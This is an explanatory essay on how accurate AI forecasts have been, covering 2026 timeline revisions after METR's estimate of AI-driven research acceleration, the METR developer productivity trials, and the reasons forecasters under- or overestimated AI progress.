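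In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the gain beyond normal speed was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would need a 20-fold speed-up. The gain would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19 times normal speed, which would take about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and give a date of May 2028.

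### The November 2026 revision

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes an outside assessment, published by METR in November, of how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. Over 11 weeks, a small team reviewed internal performance data, computing use, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and that AI assistance accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

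Within days the AI Futures Project had revised its dates again. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone had sped up progress at Anthropic to about 1.7 times its historical rate (80% of a doubling in proportional terms, or 2^0.8). Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been below 4% even in the group's most aggressive model, Kokotajlo's.

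All of the group's forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. This is an AI so capable that a company would rather use it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Its simple extrapolations put the Superhuman AI Researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. The median was February 2027 when the group kept only the runs of its main model that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up.

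The February date relies on METR's estimate, which is uncertain. Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the team analyzed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, and that much of this evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

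How far a forecaster should change their estimate depends on how often METR would report such a figure by mistake. Suppose a forecaster gives a 4% chance to a speed-up of at least 1.7, and METR would report one 80% of the time if it were real. If METR would also report one 20% of the time when the true figure was lower, its report raises the probability to only 14%. If METR would make that mistake 5% of the time, the probability rises to 40%. A forecaster who already suspected that the model was too conservative would start above 4% and end higher.

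Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks a doubling in the pace of progress implies a much larger speedup in research labor. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reasons that progress depends partly on growth in computing power, which AI has not sped up, so improvements in algorithms must be coming two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. In a simple model where labor and experiments matter equally, labor must therefore have sped up by the square of that, or four to nine times. After allowing for easy improvements running out sooner, Cotra guesses that the speedup is about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold. Cotra writes that if such gains keep compounding, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

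Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress in October 2026, according to Decrypt, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The two reports may both be right, since the companies use AI and measure progress differently. In late November, however, The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at DeepMind, had called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

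The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that dates should move earlier but thinks the AI Futures Project has moved them too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also argues that many people revising their timelines should have done so months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast their internal work was going. Nordhaus made the same complaint about inefficient forecasts.

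The August forecast gives Mowshowitz some support. In an Anthropic survey in April, staff thought AI made them about four times as productive at programming. Kokotajlo suspected they were exaggerating and used a factor of two. The surveys also implied that the gain was doubling every 3.6 months. With a starting factor of four and that doubling rate, the same method gives a 20-fold speed-up in under ten months, around June 2027 instead of May 2028.

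But Kokotajlo had a reason for the discount. A METR study published in February had measured a programming speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, although METR thought this was an underestimate because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. With one source at about 1.1 and another at 4, 2 was a reasonable compromise, and it was not obvious in August whether the next evidence would raise or lower it. By then, however, the group had moved its dates earlier twice in a row, and it did so again in November.

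## Which AI forecasts have been too fast?

Forecasters have overestimated AI mostly in predicting when it would take over some kind of human work and how much it would help or worry people. They have made these errors since the field began, whereas forecasts of test scores have more often been too slow.

### Early predictions

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new mathematical theorem. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, 29 years after the deadline. In 1996 a computer program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s.

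In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Marvin Minsky of MIT wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, though Minsky later disputed the quotation.

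Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala found 95 dated predictions of human-level AI for *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). More than a third put it 15 to 25 years away.

Every forecast of human-level AI whose date has passed was too fast, and nobody can tell which forecasts were too slow until human-level AI arrives.

Repeating "twenty years" for decades is not necessarily a mistake, because if the chance of arrival is the same every year, the median wait never changes. A forecaster who had said "twenty years" on that basis since 1965 would have had a one-in-eight chance of still waiting in 2025. Simon, however, made a confident prediction for 1985 rather than giving a range of possible dates.

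### Radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks helped start the current AI boom, said that people should stop training radiologists. He thought AI would read scans better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. Both deadlines have passed, but hospitals still employ radiologists, and American training programs offered a record number of radiology places in 2025. Hinton told *The New York Times* that year that he had been talking only about analyzing images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

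His statement combined a forecast about software with a forecast about jobs. Programs did match radiologists on some narrow tasks within a few years. But radiologists also examine patients, perform procedures and advise other doctors, so even a correct forecast about reading scans would not have been enough to predict how many radiologists hospitals would need.

### Predictions by company leaders

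Heads of technology companies have often given dates that turned out to be too early.

| Who | When | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, Tesla | October 2016 | A Tesla will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Tesla made no such trip by then |
| Elon Musk, Tesla | April 2019 | More than a million driverless Tesla taxis in 2020 | Tesla opened a small service in June 2025, with an employee in each car |
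| Elon Musk, xAI | March 2024 | AI will probably be smarter than any single human in 2025 | It was not |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | March 2025 | AI will write 90% of code by June–September 2025 | It did not |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | March 2025 | AI may write essentially all code by about March 2026 | It did not in the industry as a whole |
| Anthropic | March 2025 | AI as capable as Nobel Prize winners in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027 | Open |

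Cotra's January 2026 post on Planned Obsolescence is relevant to Musk's 2024 prediction. She wrote that AI research would basically grind to a halt if companies left it entirely to AI.

Amodei's predictions about code are harder to score because it is unclear whose code he meant. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, concluded in late 2025 that the 90% prediction had not come true, although AI was probably writing most of the code that Anthropic's staff committed. Across the industry the share was much lower. METR (2026) estimated in February that Anthropic's Claude Code had written about 4% of the changes that programmers submitted to GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. Other AI tools added to that share, but the total was still far below 100%.

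Even an accurate forecast of the share of code AI writes would be a poor guide to how useful AI is. Redwood Research points out that Anthropic's employees reported a speed-up of only 20–40% when AI was already writing much of their code.

Anthropic's prediction of Nobel-level AI is still open. Redwood Research gave it about a 6% chance and proposed counting it as false if, by July 2027, AI obviously cannot automate AI research, remote scientific work or most white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. Redwood also estimated that, for the prediction to come true, Anthropic's research engineers would need to be about 1.8 times as productive by March 2026, almost 3 times by June and 5 times by September.

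Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in April 2026, which was ahead of that schedule, but Kokotajlo's more cautious August estimate of a twofold gain was behind it. Redwood Research's skepticism also rested partly on a trend that implied AI would reach a time horizon of three hours at an 80% success rate by the end of 2026. METR reported a model past that mark in May.

People remember failed predictions by famous executives, so a list like this exaggerates how often they are wrong. Eric Schmidt's prediction about mathematics, for example, turned out well. A fairer sample comes from State of AI Report (2026), an annual review that makes predictions for the coming year and later grades all of them. Of 69 predictions, it graded 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses.

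Most of these predictions are that something will happen within a year, so they fail when it doesn't. Developments that nobody on the team thought of aren't counted. Such a list will therefore contain many forecasts that were too fast and few that were too slow, even if the forecasters have no bias.

### The *AI 2027* scenario

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, has measured how far reality lagged behind the scenario's numerical predictions. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) calculates a pace for each one, where 100% means that a quantity changed as fast as the scenario depicted and 50% means half as fast. For example, the scenario predicted that the leading company would reach a valuation of $500 billion in June 2025. OpenAI, valued at $300 billion when the scenario came out in April, reached $500 billion only in October. The increase took six months instead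 of two, a pace of about one-third.

Overall, they put progress at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. Results varied widely:

- On SWE-bench Verified, the scenario had scores rising from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025. The best score was 74.5%.
- OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion at the end of 2025, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.
- Time horizons grew at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the group's model that matched the scenario. They grew at only 66% of the pace shown on the graph that the group had published, which contained an error.

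The 65% figure depends on how the 15 predictions are combined. It comes from averaging within each category first, so that the seven predictions about computing power don't dominate. Averaging all 15 directly gives 75%, and their median is 84%.

By July 2026 the group's estimate was about 75%, and its August update gave a range of 70–90%. In August, however, the AI Futures Project stopped scoring the predictions for mid-2025 benchmarks, including the SWE-bench miss, and for late-2025 computing power, so the increase does not necessarily mean that progress had caught up.

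The February grading found that AI's contribution to software research was advancing at only 17% of the scenario's pace. A member of the team explained in a reply on the blog Second Thoughts that the score was low mostly because the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI was already helping when the scenario began. By November, AI's acceleration of research was five months ahead of the scenario, according to a calculation Lifland and colleagues made from METR's uncertain estimate for Anthropic.

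It is also unclear whether a pace of 65% or 75% was a forecasting error. The authors said they aimed for predictive accuracy, but their median dates were later than 2027. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, co-author Scott Alexander suggested reading it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario. If that was right, reality should be slower than the scenario about four times out of five, so a lag is the expected result. People who took the scenario as the authors' median forecast would still have been misled.

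### A trial with experienced programmers

The best-measured overestimate of AI's usefulness comes from a trial of AI programming tools. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 open-source developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code.

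Each developer listed real tasks that needed doing and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. When AI was allowed, they could choose any tool or none, and most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, along with Anthropic's Claude models. The developers recorded their screens and reported their time on the 246 tasks they completed, which took two hours on average. METR paid them $150 an hour.

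Before seeing the results, 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts also predicted the effect. They had detailed information about the trial and could earn $50, or in some cases $100, for an accurate forecast.

| Forecaster | Predicted change in time | Measured change | Error, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | −39% | +19% | +58 |
| Machine learning experts | −38% | +19% | +57 |
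| Developers, before the tasks | −24% | +19% | +43 |
| Developers, looking back afterward | −20% | +19% | +39 |

A positive error here means that the work took longer than forecast, so the forecast overestimated how much AI would help. Developers took 19% longer when they could use AI (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39% longer). Even if the true slowdown were only 2%, the developers' own forecast would have been wrong by 26 percentage points.

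The developers were good at judging which tasks would take longer. Their time estimates had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with and without AI. They misjudged only how much AI would help, and their opinion on that barely changed after they finished the work.

Tasks with AI took 34% longer on average, but by chance those tasks were slightly harder, according to the developers' earlier estimates. Becker and colleagues corrected for this and got a 19% slowdown. They examined 21 possible causes and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, and they already knew their projects so well that AI had little to add. The projects were large and complicated, and AI lacked the developers' unwritten knowledge. AI was also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output.

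Becker and colleagues caution that programmers on small or unfamiliar projects might have saved time, and that better models might soon help these developers. The three groups' forecasts count as only one test of bias, because they all concerned the same result. If the trial had taken place on newer projects, all three might have been close to correct.

### The follow-up trial

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time on tasks (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more), though both intervals include zero.

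METR considers these results unreliable and probably too low. Many developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30–50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason, and one developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Lower pay, $50 an hour, probably also made people choosier. Some developers ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long each task took.

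*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalyzed METR's data to test how much the missing tasks and developers might matter. The data imply an overall speed-up of about 6%. Under assumptions chosen to favor large gains, the speed-up rose to about 20%, though the analyst did not present this as a best guess.

The economists and machine learning experts may therefore have been partly right, but too early. The 38–39% saving they predicted is at the very edge of the interval for returning developers in late 2025, and better tools have come out since. Anthropic reported that its staff were adding eight times as much code a day as before AI. In a July 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa argued from this figure that the company's researchers were probably more than twice as productive with coding agents.

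However, more code does not always mean more useful work. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes data that the software company Faros AI gathered from 22,000 developers. By May 2026, individual developers were producing more, but code review time and bugs per developer had grown several times faster than output.

People's own estimates of their gains from AI remain much higher than the gains measured in the trials. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When asked about the value of their work instead, respondents reported a median gain of 1.4 to 2 times. They may have used AI on many quick but low-value tasks. METR looked closely at seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could check the public work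 of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

### Do forecasters underestimate capability and overestimate impact?

A popular summary of AI forecasts is that people underestimate what models can do and overestimate how much it will matter. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's version is that models are becoming impressive at the rate predicted by people who expect human-level AI soon, but useful only at the slower rate predicted by people who expect it later.

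Javier Prieto's analysis of 69 Metaculus questions for Open Philanthropy (2023) seems to support this, since only the benchmark forecasts were too slow. The overestimates in the other categories were often large. When a forecast was too high, the outcome was more likely to fall in the bottom tenth of the predicted range than between there and the middle. Prieto thought the results were consistent with AI advancing quickly on well-defined tests while attention to AI and its real-world effects lag behind.

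Prieto also gave reasons to doubt that picture. The number of papers published over six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on interest in AI. Most of the questions came due before or soon after the release of ChatGPT. Nobody else had thoroughly checked the results.

A further problem is that computing power and papers do not measure AI's impacts. Developers use computing power to build AI, and papers mostly show what researchers are working on. The only impact measures in the analysis were economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies. Forecasts of these were slightly too high, but the error was small enough to be due to chance.

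One of the two clearer measures of impact in the 2025 AI Digest survey was the share of Americans who would call computers or advancing technology the country's most important problem. According to Epoch AI, the share was about 0.4% when the survey opened, the median forecast for the end of 2025 was 2%, and the outcome was 0.625%. Some of the highest forecasts came from people who expected job losses and safety fears to alarm the public. The AI Futures Project likewise says its forecast of public attention was its biggest error in *AI 2027*, though it doubts that this poll question captures how much attention AI now gets.

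Forecasters underestimated the other measure, company revenue. Cotra, who overestimated most benchmark results and underestimated revenue, noted that this was the reverse of the usual summary.

At least one forecast of AI revenue has been too high. *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, sketched a path in which a single large company would earn about $100 billion a year from AI by mid-2026. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) found that revenue was behind that path, although OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $100 billion in July.

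It is too early to score most forecasts of AI's effect on the whole economy. In 2023 Goldman Sachs estimated that AI that generates text and images could raise world GDP by 7% over ten years. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise US productivity by less than 0.7% over ten years. The effects measured early on were small. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to employment records through 2024 and found that chatbots saved their users about 3% of their working time on average but had no detectable effect on pay or hours. These small effects do not show that forecasters expected too much, since most members of the LEAP panel had predicted no large effects by now.

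Forecasters' errors about AI's impact have therefore gone in both directions, depending on what they were forecasting. They overestimated public concern about AI and how much time it saved experienced programmers in early 2025. They underestimated how much people would use AI and how much customers would pay for it.

Revenue is the main counterexample to the summary, but it measures what customers pay, and they can misjudge what they gain. The developers in the first METR trial believed that AI had cut the time their tasks took by 20% when it had increased it by 19%, and people who believe that would gladly pay for a subscription. In METR's 2026 survey, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month, though METR considers this weak evidence. The follow-up trial suggests that the tools now save at least some time, so part of the revenue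 probably reflects real gains.

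## Which explanations fit the errors in AI forecasts?

The best explanation for most of the AI forecasts that were too low is that forecasters expected fast progress to slow down. There is better evidence about forecasters' reasoning for AI than for most interest rate or solar forecasts, because several surveys asked people to explain their numbers. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that participants in the first three surveys of the expert panel LEAP wrote 1.7 million words of explanation.

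People can make up reasons for a number after choosing it, and many give none. In the 2025 AI Digest survey, 317 people forecast AI companies' revenue, but only 33 explained how they made their forecasts. Checking whether the forecasts match the stated reasons is therefore worthwhile.

### Caught between two trends

In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. Todd says his forecasts often fell about halfway between the faster trend and the older one, and that this was a big reason they were too low.

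Suppose AI's time horizon, the length of software tasks it completes half the time, is 5 hours. If it doubles every seven months, as it did on the older trend, it will reach 5 × 2^(12/7), or about 16 hours, after a year. If it doubles every four months, it will reach 5 × 2³, or 40 hours. A forecaster who cannot tell which trend will hold might predict 26 hours, the geometric mean of the two. The table shows what happens if the fast trend holds and the forecaster repeats this every year, starting from the latest result.

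| Year | Hours at the start | Older trend | Forecast | Outcome | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 16 | 26 | 40 | 36% |
| 2 | 40 | 131 | 205 | 320 | 36% |
| 3 | 320 | 1,050 | 1,640 | 2,560 | 36% |

The compromise is reasonable at first. If progress had returned to the older trend, a forecast of 40 hours would have been more than twice the outcome. How long the forecaster should keep compromising depends on how noisy the measurements are. METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Suppose every measurement is that noisy, with errors that follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and the forecaster starts by giving each trend a 50% chance. A result of 40 hours after one year raises the chance of the fast trend to only about 72%. A result of 320 hours after two years, when the older trend predicts 54, would alone raise it to about 98%. It is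 therefore easy to excuse a forecaster's first low forecast, but not a third.

Cotra's January 2026 forecast of 24 hours came from a similar compromise. Cotra explained on Planned Obsolescence that the forecast was a little above the long-run trend because the recent trend might be faster, but gave only about a 20% chance to more than 40 hours, roughly what doubling every four months would produce.

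LEAP's forecasts that spring were closer to the older trend. The median expert expected the 80% time horizon to rise from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which implies a doubling about every seven months. Todd's forecast of 6 hours implied a doubling about every four months. By April 2026 forecasters had seen more than a year of faster progress, so uncertainty about whether it was real explains the slower forecasts less well than it did in early 2025.

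### Reading scores on the wrong scale

Todd also says he did not fully appreciate that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can be as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. In both cases the model solves twice as many problems. Someone who counts percentage points would treat the first rise as a small gain and expect another small gain next time.

The doubling rule fails as scores approach 100%, because a score of 60% cannot double. One solution is to use odds, the share of problems solved divided by the share not solved. Rises from 2% to 4%, from 10% to 20% and from 90% to 95% all roughly double the odds. The table starts with a score that has risen from 2% to 4% in six months and continues that trend in three ways.

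| Time after the 4% score | Adding 2 points every six months | Doubling every six months | Multiplying the odds by the same factor every six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8% | 16% | 15% |
| 2 years | 12% | 64% | 42% |
| 3 years | 16% | Impossible | 75% |
| 4 years | 20% | Impossible | 93% |

Errors in a benchmark can also keep the highest possible score below 100%. Epoch AI adjusts scores on benchmarks with known mistakes, and it found an error rate of 43% in the first version of FrontierMath. If every faulty problem counted against the models, the highest possible score was about 57%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a major update in June 2026 that addressed the errors. Under the same assumption, the 94% that AI scored in September would correspond to about 54% on the old version. The median LEAP expert had forecast 55% for the end of 2027, so by this rough estimate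 the forecast was a little over a year too late, a smaller miss than the raw scores suggest.

The largest early miss came from badly underestimating the speed of progress, not from using the wrong scale. In the 2021 contest, participants expected the best score on MATH to rise from 6.9% to 12.7% in the first year and to 52% by 2025. As a group, they expected a sensible S-shaped curve, with the odds of a correct answer about doubling every year. The odds actually rose almost 14-fold in the first year.

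LEAP's experts expected progress to slow even on the odds scale. The best FrontierMath score had risen from about 2% to 19% in the months before their first survey. Their median forecasts of the best score were 31% for the end of 2025, 55% for 2027 and 75% for 2030. These medians imply that the odds would grow by about 65% a year in 2026 and 2027, and by about 35% a year after that. On the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro, the medians imply that the odds would more than double in about a year and then grow by about 32% a year until 2030.

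Many of the people with low FrontierMath forecasts wrote that the fastest progress was over and that scores were nearing the flat end of an S-curve. But if the curve ends at 100%, scores rise fastest at 50%, and the best score was only 19%. Even with a ceiling of 57%, scores would have risen fastest at about 28%.

### Outdated starting figures

The 2025 AI Digest survey gave respondents an outdated figure for AI companies' revenue, $4.7 billion instead of $6.4 billion. Epoch AI calculated that tripling the correct figure, the fastest growth that many respondents seemed to expect, gives $19.2 billion. The median forecast was $16 billion, so starting from the correct figure would have reduced the $14.4 billion miss by $3.2 billion, or a little over a fifth.

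That may be an underestimate, because the median forecast was 3.4 times the figure in the survey. Applying the same growth to $6.4 billion would have given a forecast of about $21.8 billion and removed two-fifths of the error. The rest came from revenue growing much faster than respondents expected.

An incorrect starting figure explains the whole error in forecasts of the share of work that people do with AI's help. LEAP showed its panelists an estimate of 2%, from an early version of a study that later put the share at about 4.1%. Most panelists expected the share to double to 4% by the end of 2025. It reached 5.7%, which is only about 40% above the corrected figure. Doubling the corrected figure would have given a forecast of 8.2%, which is too high. A tally of AI forecasts would therefore count this one as too low, although the panelists overestimated how fast AI use would grow.

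### Judging tests by how hard they look

Forecasters underestimated AI performance on the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench by 20 points, their largest error on any benchmark in the 2025 survey. Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations and found that some respondents had said the test looked hard without extrapolating the trend in scores. Others thought AI companies would avoid reporting high scores, because a model that is good at hacking would attract scrutiny.

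Similar reasoning led to other low forecasts. People who made low forecasts for OSWorld, a test of computer use, tended to think it required visual skills that language models lacked. But models could do much of it without looking at a screen. Many respondents correctly expected that AI would struggle to invent new biological threats. But they did not expect it to give meaningful help to people with only basic training, and that help was enough for OpenAI to raise its risk rating.

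Forecasters made the same kind of judgment about mathematics. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), panelists who doubted that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem often argued that current systems match patterns and cannot invent new concepts. Todd thought there might be a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights.

Extrapolating the trend would have helped with Cybench, but there was no trend in solved Millennium problems, so forecasters had to decide whether progress on tests such as FrontierMath would carry over to them. Experts who knew the mathematics best could explain in detail why the problems were hard for people, but they overestimated how much they could infer from this about how hard the problems were for AI.

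### Base rates and past hype

Superforecasters often start from a base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past. Many panelists with low forecasts on the Millennium question pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. That is a rate of about 4% a year. The table compares the forecast this rate implies, counting from September 2025, with the median LEAP expert's forecast.

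| By the end of | Chance implied by one solution every 25 years | Median expert |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 9% | 10% |
| 2030 | 19% | 20% |
| 2040 | 46% | 60% |

For the two earlier dates, the median expert gave AI about the same chance as someone would if they assumed the future would resemble the previous 25 years. The match may be partly a coincidence, since a quarter of the experts gave 10% or less for 2030 and another quarter gave 50% or more.

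Some of the caution also came from the rules of the question. The Clay Mathematics Institute waits at least two years after publication before it accepts a solution. A solution published in 2026 therefore cannot count by the end of 2027, so even a 10% forecast for that date was probably too high. The panel's forecasts for 2030 and 2040, however, may prove too low.

Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, explained his answers in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. He used the two-year rule to put 2027 at 2%, but he gave 40% for 2030, twice the panel's median. His biggest influence was Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in early 2025 that the company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. Mayland had to judge whether Hassabis was exaggerating. He also asked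 himself how his forecast might fail and concluded that he was more likely to have underestimated AI than overestimated it.

Hassabis was nearly right about when the Navier–Stokes problem would be solved, although OpenAI was the one to release a solution, in September 2026. Other panelists gave company claims little weight, and some cited Elon Musk's failed predictions about self-driving cars and Dario Amodei's about code. Those failures made it reasonable to discount new predictions, but this time doing so made forecasts worse.

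The 2022 tournament shows why forecasters remain cautious about progress. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and domain experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Superforecasters expected 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year to be captured directly from the air, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Superforecasters expected less progress than experts in both climate technology and AI, which made their forecasts more accurate than the experts' on climate technology but less accurate on AI.

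### Herding

If AI forecasters herded, their forecasts would cluster more closely than their own uncertainty justified, and people would move toward a published median after seeing it. There is little evidence of either. Across LEAP's questions, disagreement between experts accounted for 51% of the variation in their forecasts, and the uncertainty each expert expressed accounted for the other 49%. A panel that copied a consensus would disagree much less.

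Forecasts of FrontierMath for the end of 2025 clustered more closely. The middle half of the experts' medians ran from 27% to 37.5%, a narrower span than the typical expert's own middle range of 23% to 41%. But everyone had seen the same starting score of 19%, which would produce some clustering even without copying. The panel also had no published median to copy during the first three surveys, because the Forecasting Research Institute did not release any results until after those surveys, in November 2025.

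Later answers are harder to interpret. When LEAP asked again about AI's overall impact nine months later, superforecasters had closed about half of their gap with the experts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's published ratings. Deference to the experts could explain this change, but the experts had also raised their own ratings, and both groups had seen the same news about AI.

Forecasters could also defer to a consensus they have misjudged. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), AI research and policy experts guessed how their peers would rate the chance of digital minds, computers capable of experience, by 2040. Their average guess for the group's median was 32%, but the actual median was 50%. Experts who deferred to the supposed consensus would have given forecasts that were too low relative to the real one. The survey did not test whether anyone did so.

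Cotra gives one example of social pressure. After Cotra put a 10% chance on AI fully automating AI research by the end of 2026, several other forecasters, including some who generally expected faster progress than Cotra did, said this seemed a bit high. By March, Cotra wrote on Planned Obsolescence that 10% seemed about right again, which suggests the comments had made Cotra somewhat doubt the estimate.

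### Were the errors really the forecasters' fault?

Progress may have sped up in a way that nobody could have foreseen. Epoch AI's index of capabilities has been rising two to three times faster since September 2024, so forecasts from before then, and perhaps from early 2025, would have been too low even if forecasters had read the evidence perfectly. But forecasters also underestimated benchmark scores in 2021 and 2022, before this acceleration, and in late 2025 and 2026, after they had seen it. A separate surprise could explain each miss, but that explanation becomes less convincing as the misses accumulate.

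The choice of questions may exaggerate the pattern. The *Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* paper explains that LEAP takes questions from research papers, forecasting platforms, prominent people in AI and its own respondents, and these sources tend to focus on areas where AI is changing quickly. The Metaculus questions that Open Philanthropy commissioned covered a wider range of topics, and on those, low forecasts of benchmarks canceled out high forecasts of computing power and research papers. A survey that asks only about benchmarks will therefore make forecasters look more biased than one that also asks about these other quantities.

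Forecasters can see how fast a benchmark has been moving, so choosing a fast-moving one does not by itself make their forecasts too low. They will underestimate it only if they expect it to slow down and it does not. Choosing questions after the results are known is a bigger problem, because a reviewer may remember the surprises and forget the rest.

AI companies also train models to do well on popular tests, which can raise scores faster than it improves general ability. If forecasters overlooked this, they would underestimate scores on the tests that companies care about most. But on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test that Anthropic often features in announcements, the median forecast was 7 points too high, and some respondents had expected rapid gains because companies were working on it. In mathematics, some LEAP panelists doubted that companies would try to improve, but scores rose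 quickly. Training for tests cannot explain why forecasters underestimated revenue, or why they expected AI to take longer than it did to solve problems whose answers nobody knew.

### Which explanations have the most support?

The table ranks the explanations by how well they fit both the written reasons and the errors.

| Explanation | Errors it fits | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Expecting fast progress to slow down | Time horizons, LEAP's benchmark forecasts, most of the revenue miss | Forecasts of SWE-bench Verified were too high |
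| Relying on apparent difficulty and base rates | Cybench, help with biological weapons, open mathematics problems | It says little about revenue |
| A real acceleration that nobody could foresee | Misses in 2025 | Forecasts were also too low before it began and after it was visible |
| Outdated starting figures | Use of AI at work, part of the revenue miss | Later LEAP benchmark questions gave recent scores and still drew low forecasts |
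| Counting percentage points | Some of Todd's forecasts | The 2021 contest's forecasts followed an S-curve |
| Tests that companies train for, or the choice of questions | Some benchmark misses | Forecasters overestimated SWE-bench Verified, and they could see past trends |
| Herding | Possibly some shared caution | LEAP's experts disagreed widely |

The first three explanations overlap. Progress accelerated, and forecasters who expected it to return to its earlier pace were slow to adjust. Those who thought a test was very hard had another reason to expect a slowdown. The evidence does not show how much each explanation contributed. Most AI Digest respondents gave no reasons for their numbers. LEAP's experts wrote explanations averaging 92 words, but the published summaries list their reasons without measuring how much each one affected the forecasts.

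Forecasters also sometimes adjusted too much. On FrontierMath, the median forecast in the AI Digest survey was about 30 points too low among people who answered before OpenAI announced its o3 model and about 10 points too high among people who answered afterward. A staff member at Epoch AI, which created the benchmark, also forecast too high. Several months after the announcement, he expected scores to clearly exceed 50% by the end of 2025, and he now thinks he read too much into o3's sudden jump. A large, well-publicized result can therefore make forecasts too high even when forecasters generally underestimate progress.

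### Compared with interest rates, oil and solar power

AI forecasters' reasoning most resembles that of economists forecasting interest rates. The economists expected interest rates to return to a normal level, and the AI forecasters expected progress to return to a normal speed. Forecasts based on an old norm improve only as fast as forecasters revise it. Economists had one slow decline to learn from, which lasted about forty years. AI companies release new models every few months, and in the two-trend example the evidence is nearly conclusive after two years. AI forecasters should therefore correct this error much sooner, unless progress accelerates again before they have caught up. METR's November 2026 estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before suggests that another acceleration may already be under way.

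AI progress itself is more like solar installation because both grow exponentially, so a forecaster who underestimates the growth rate falls short by the same percentage every time. But the IEA projected almost no growth in annual solar additions, while AI forecasters expected rapid growth and still underestimated it.

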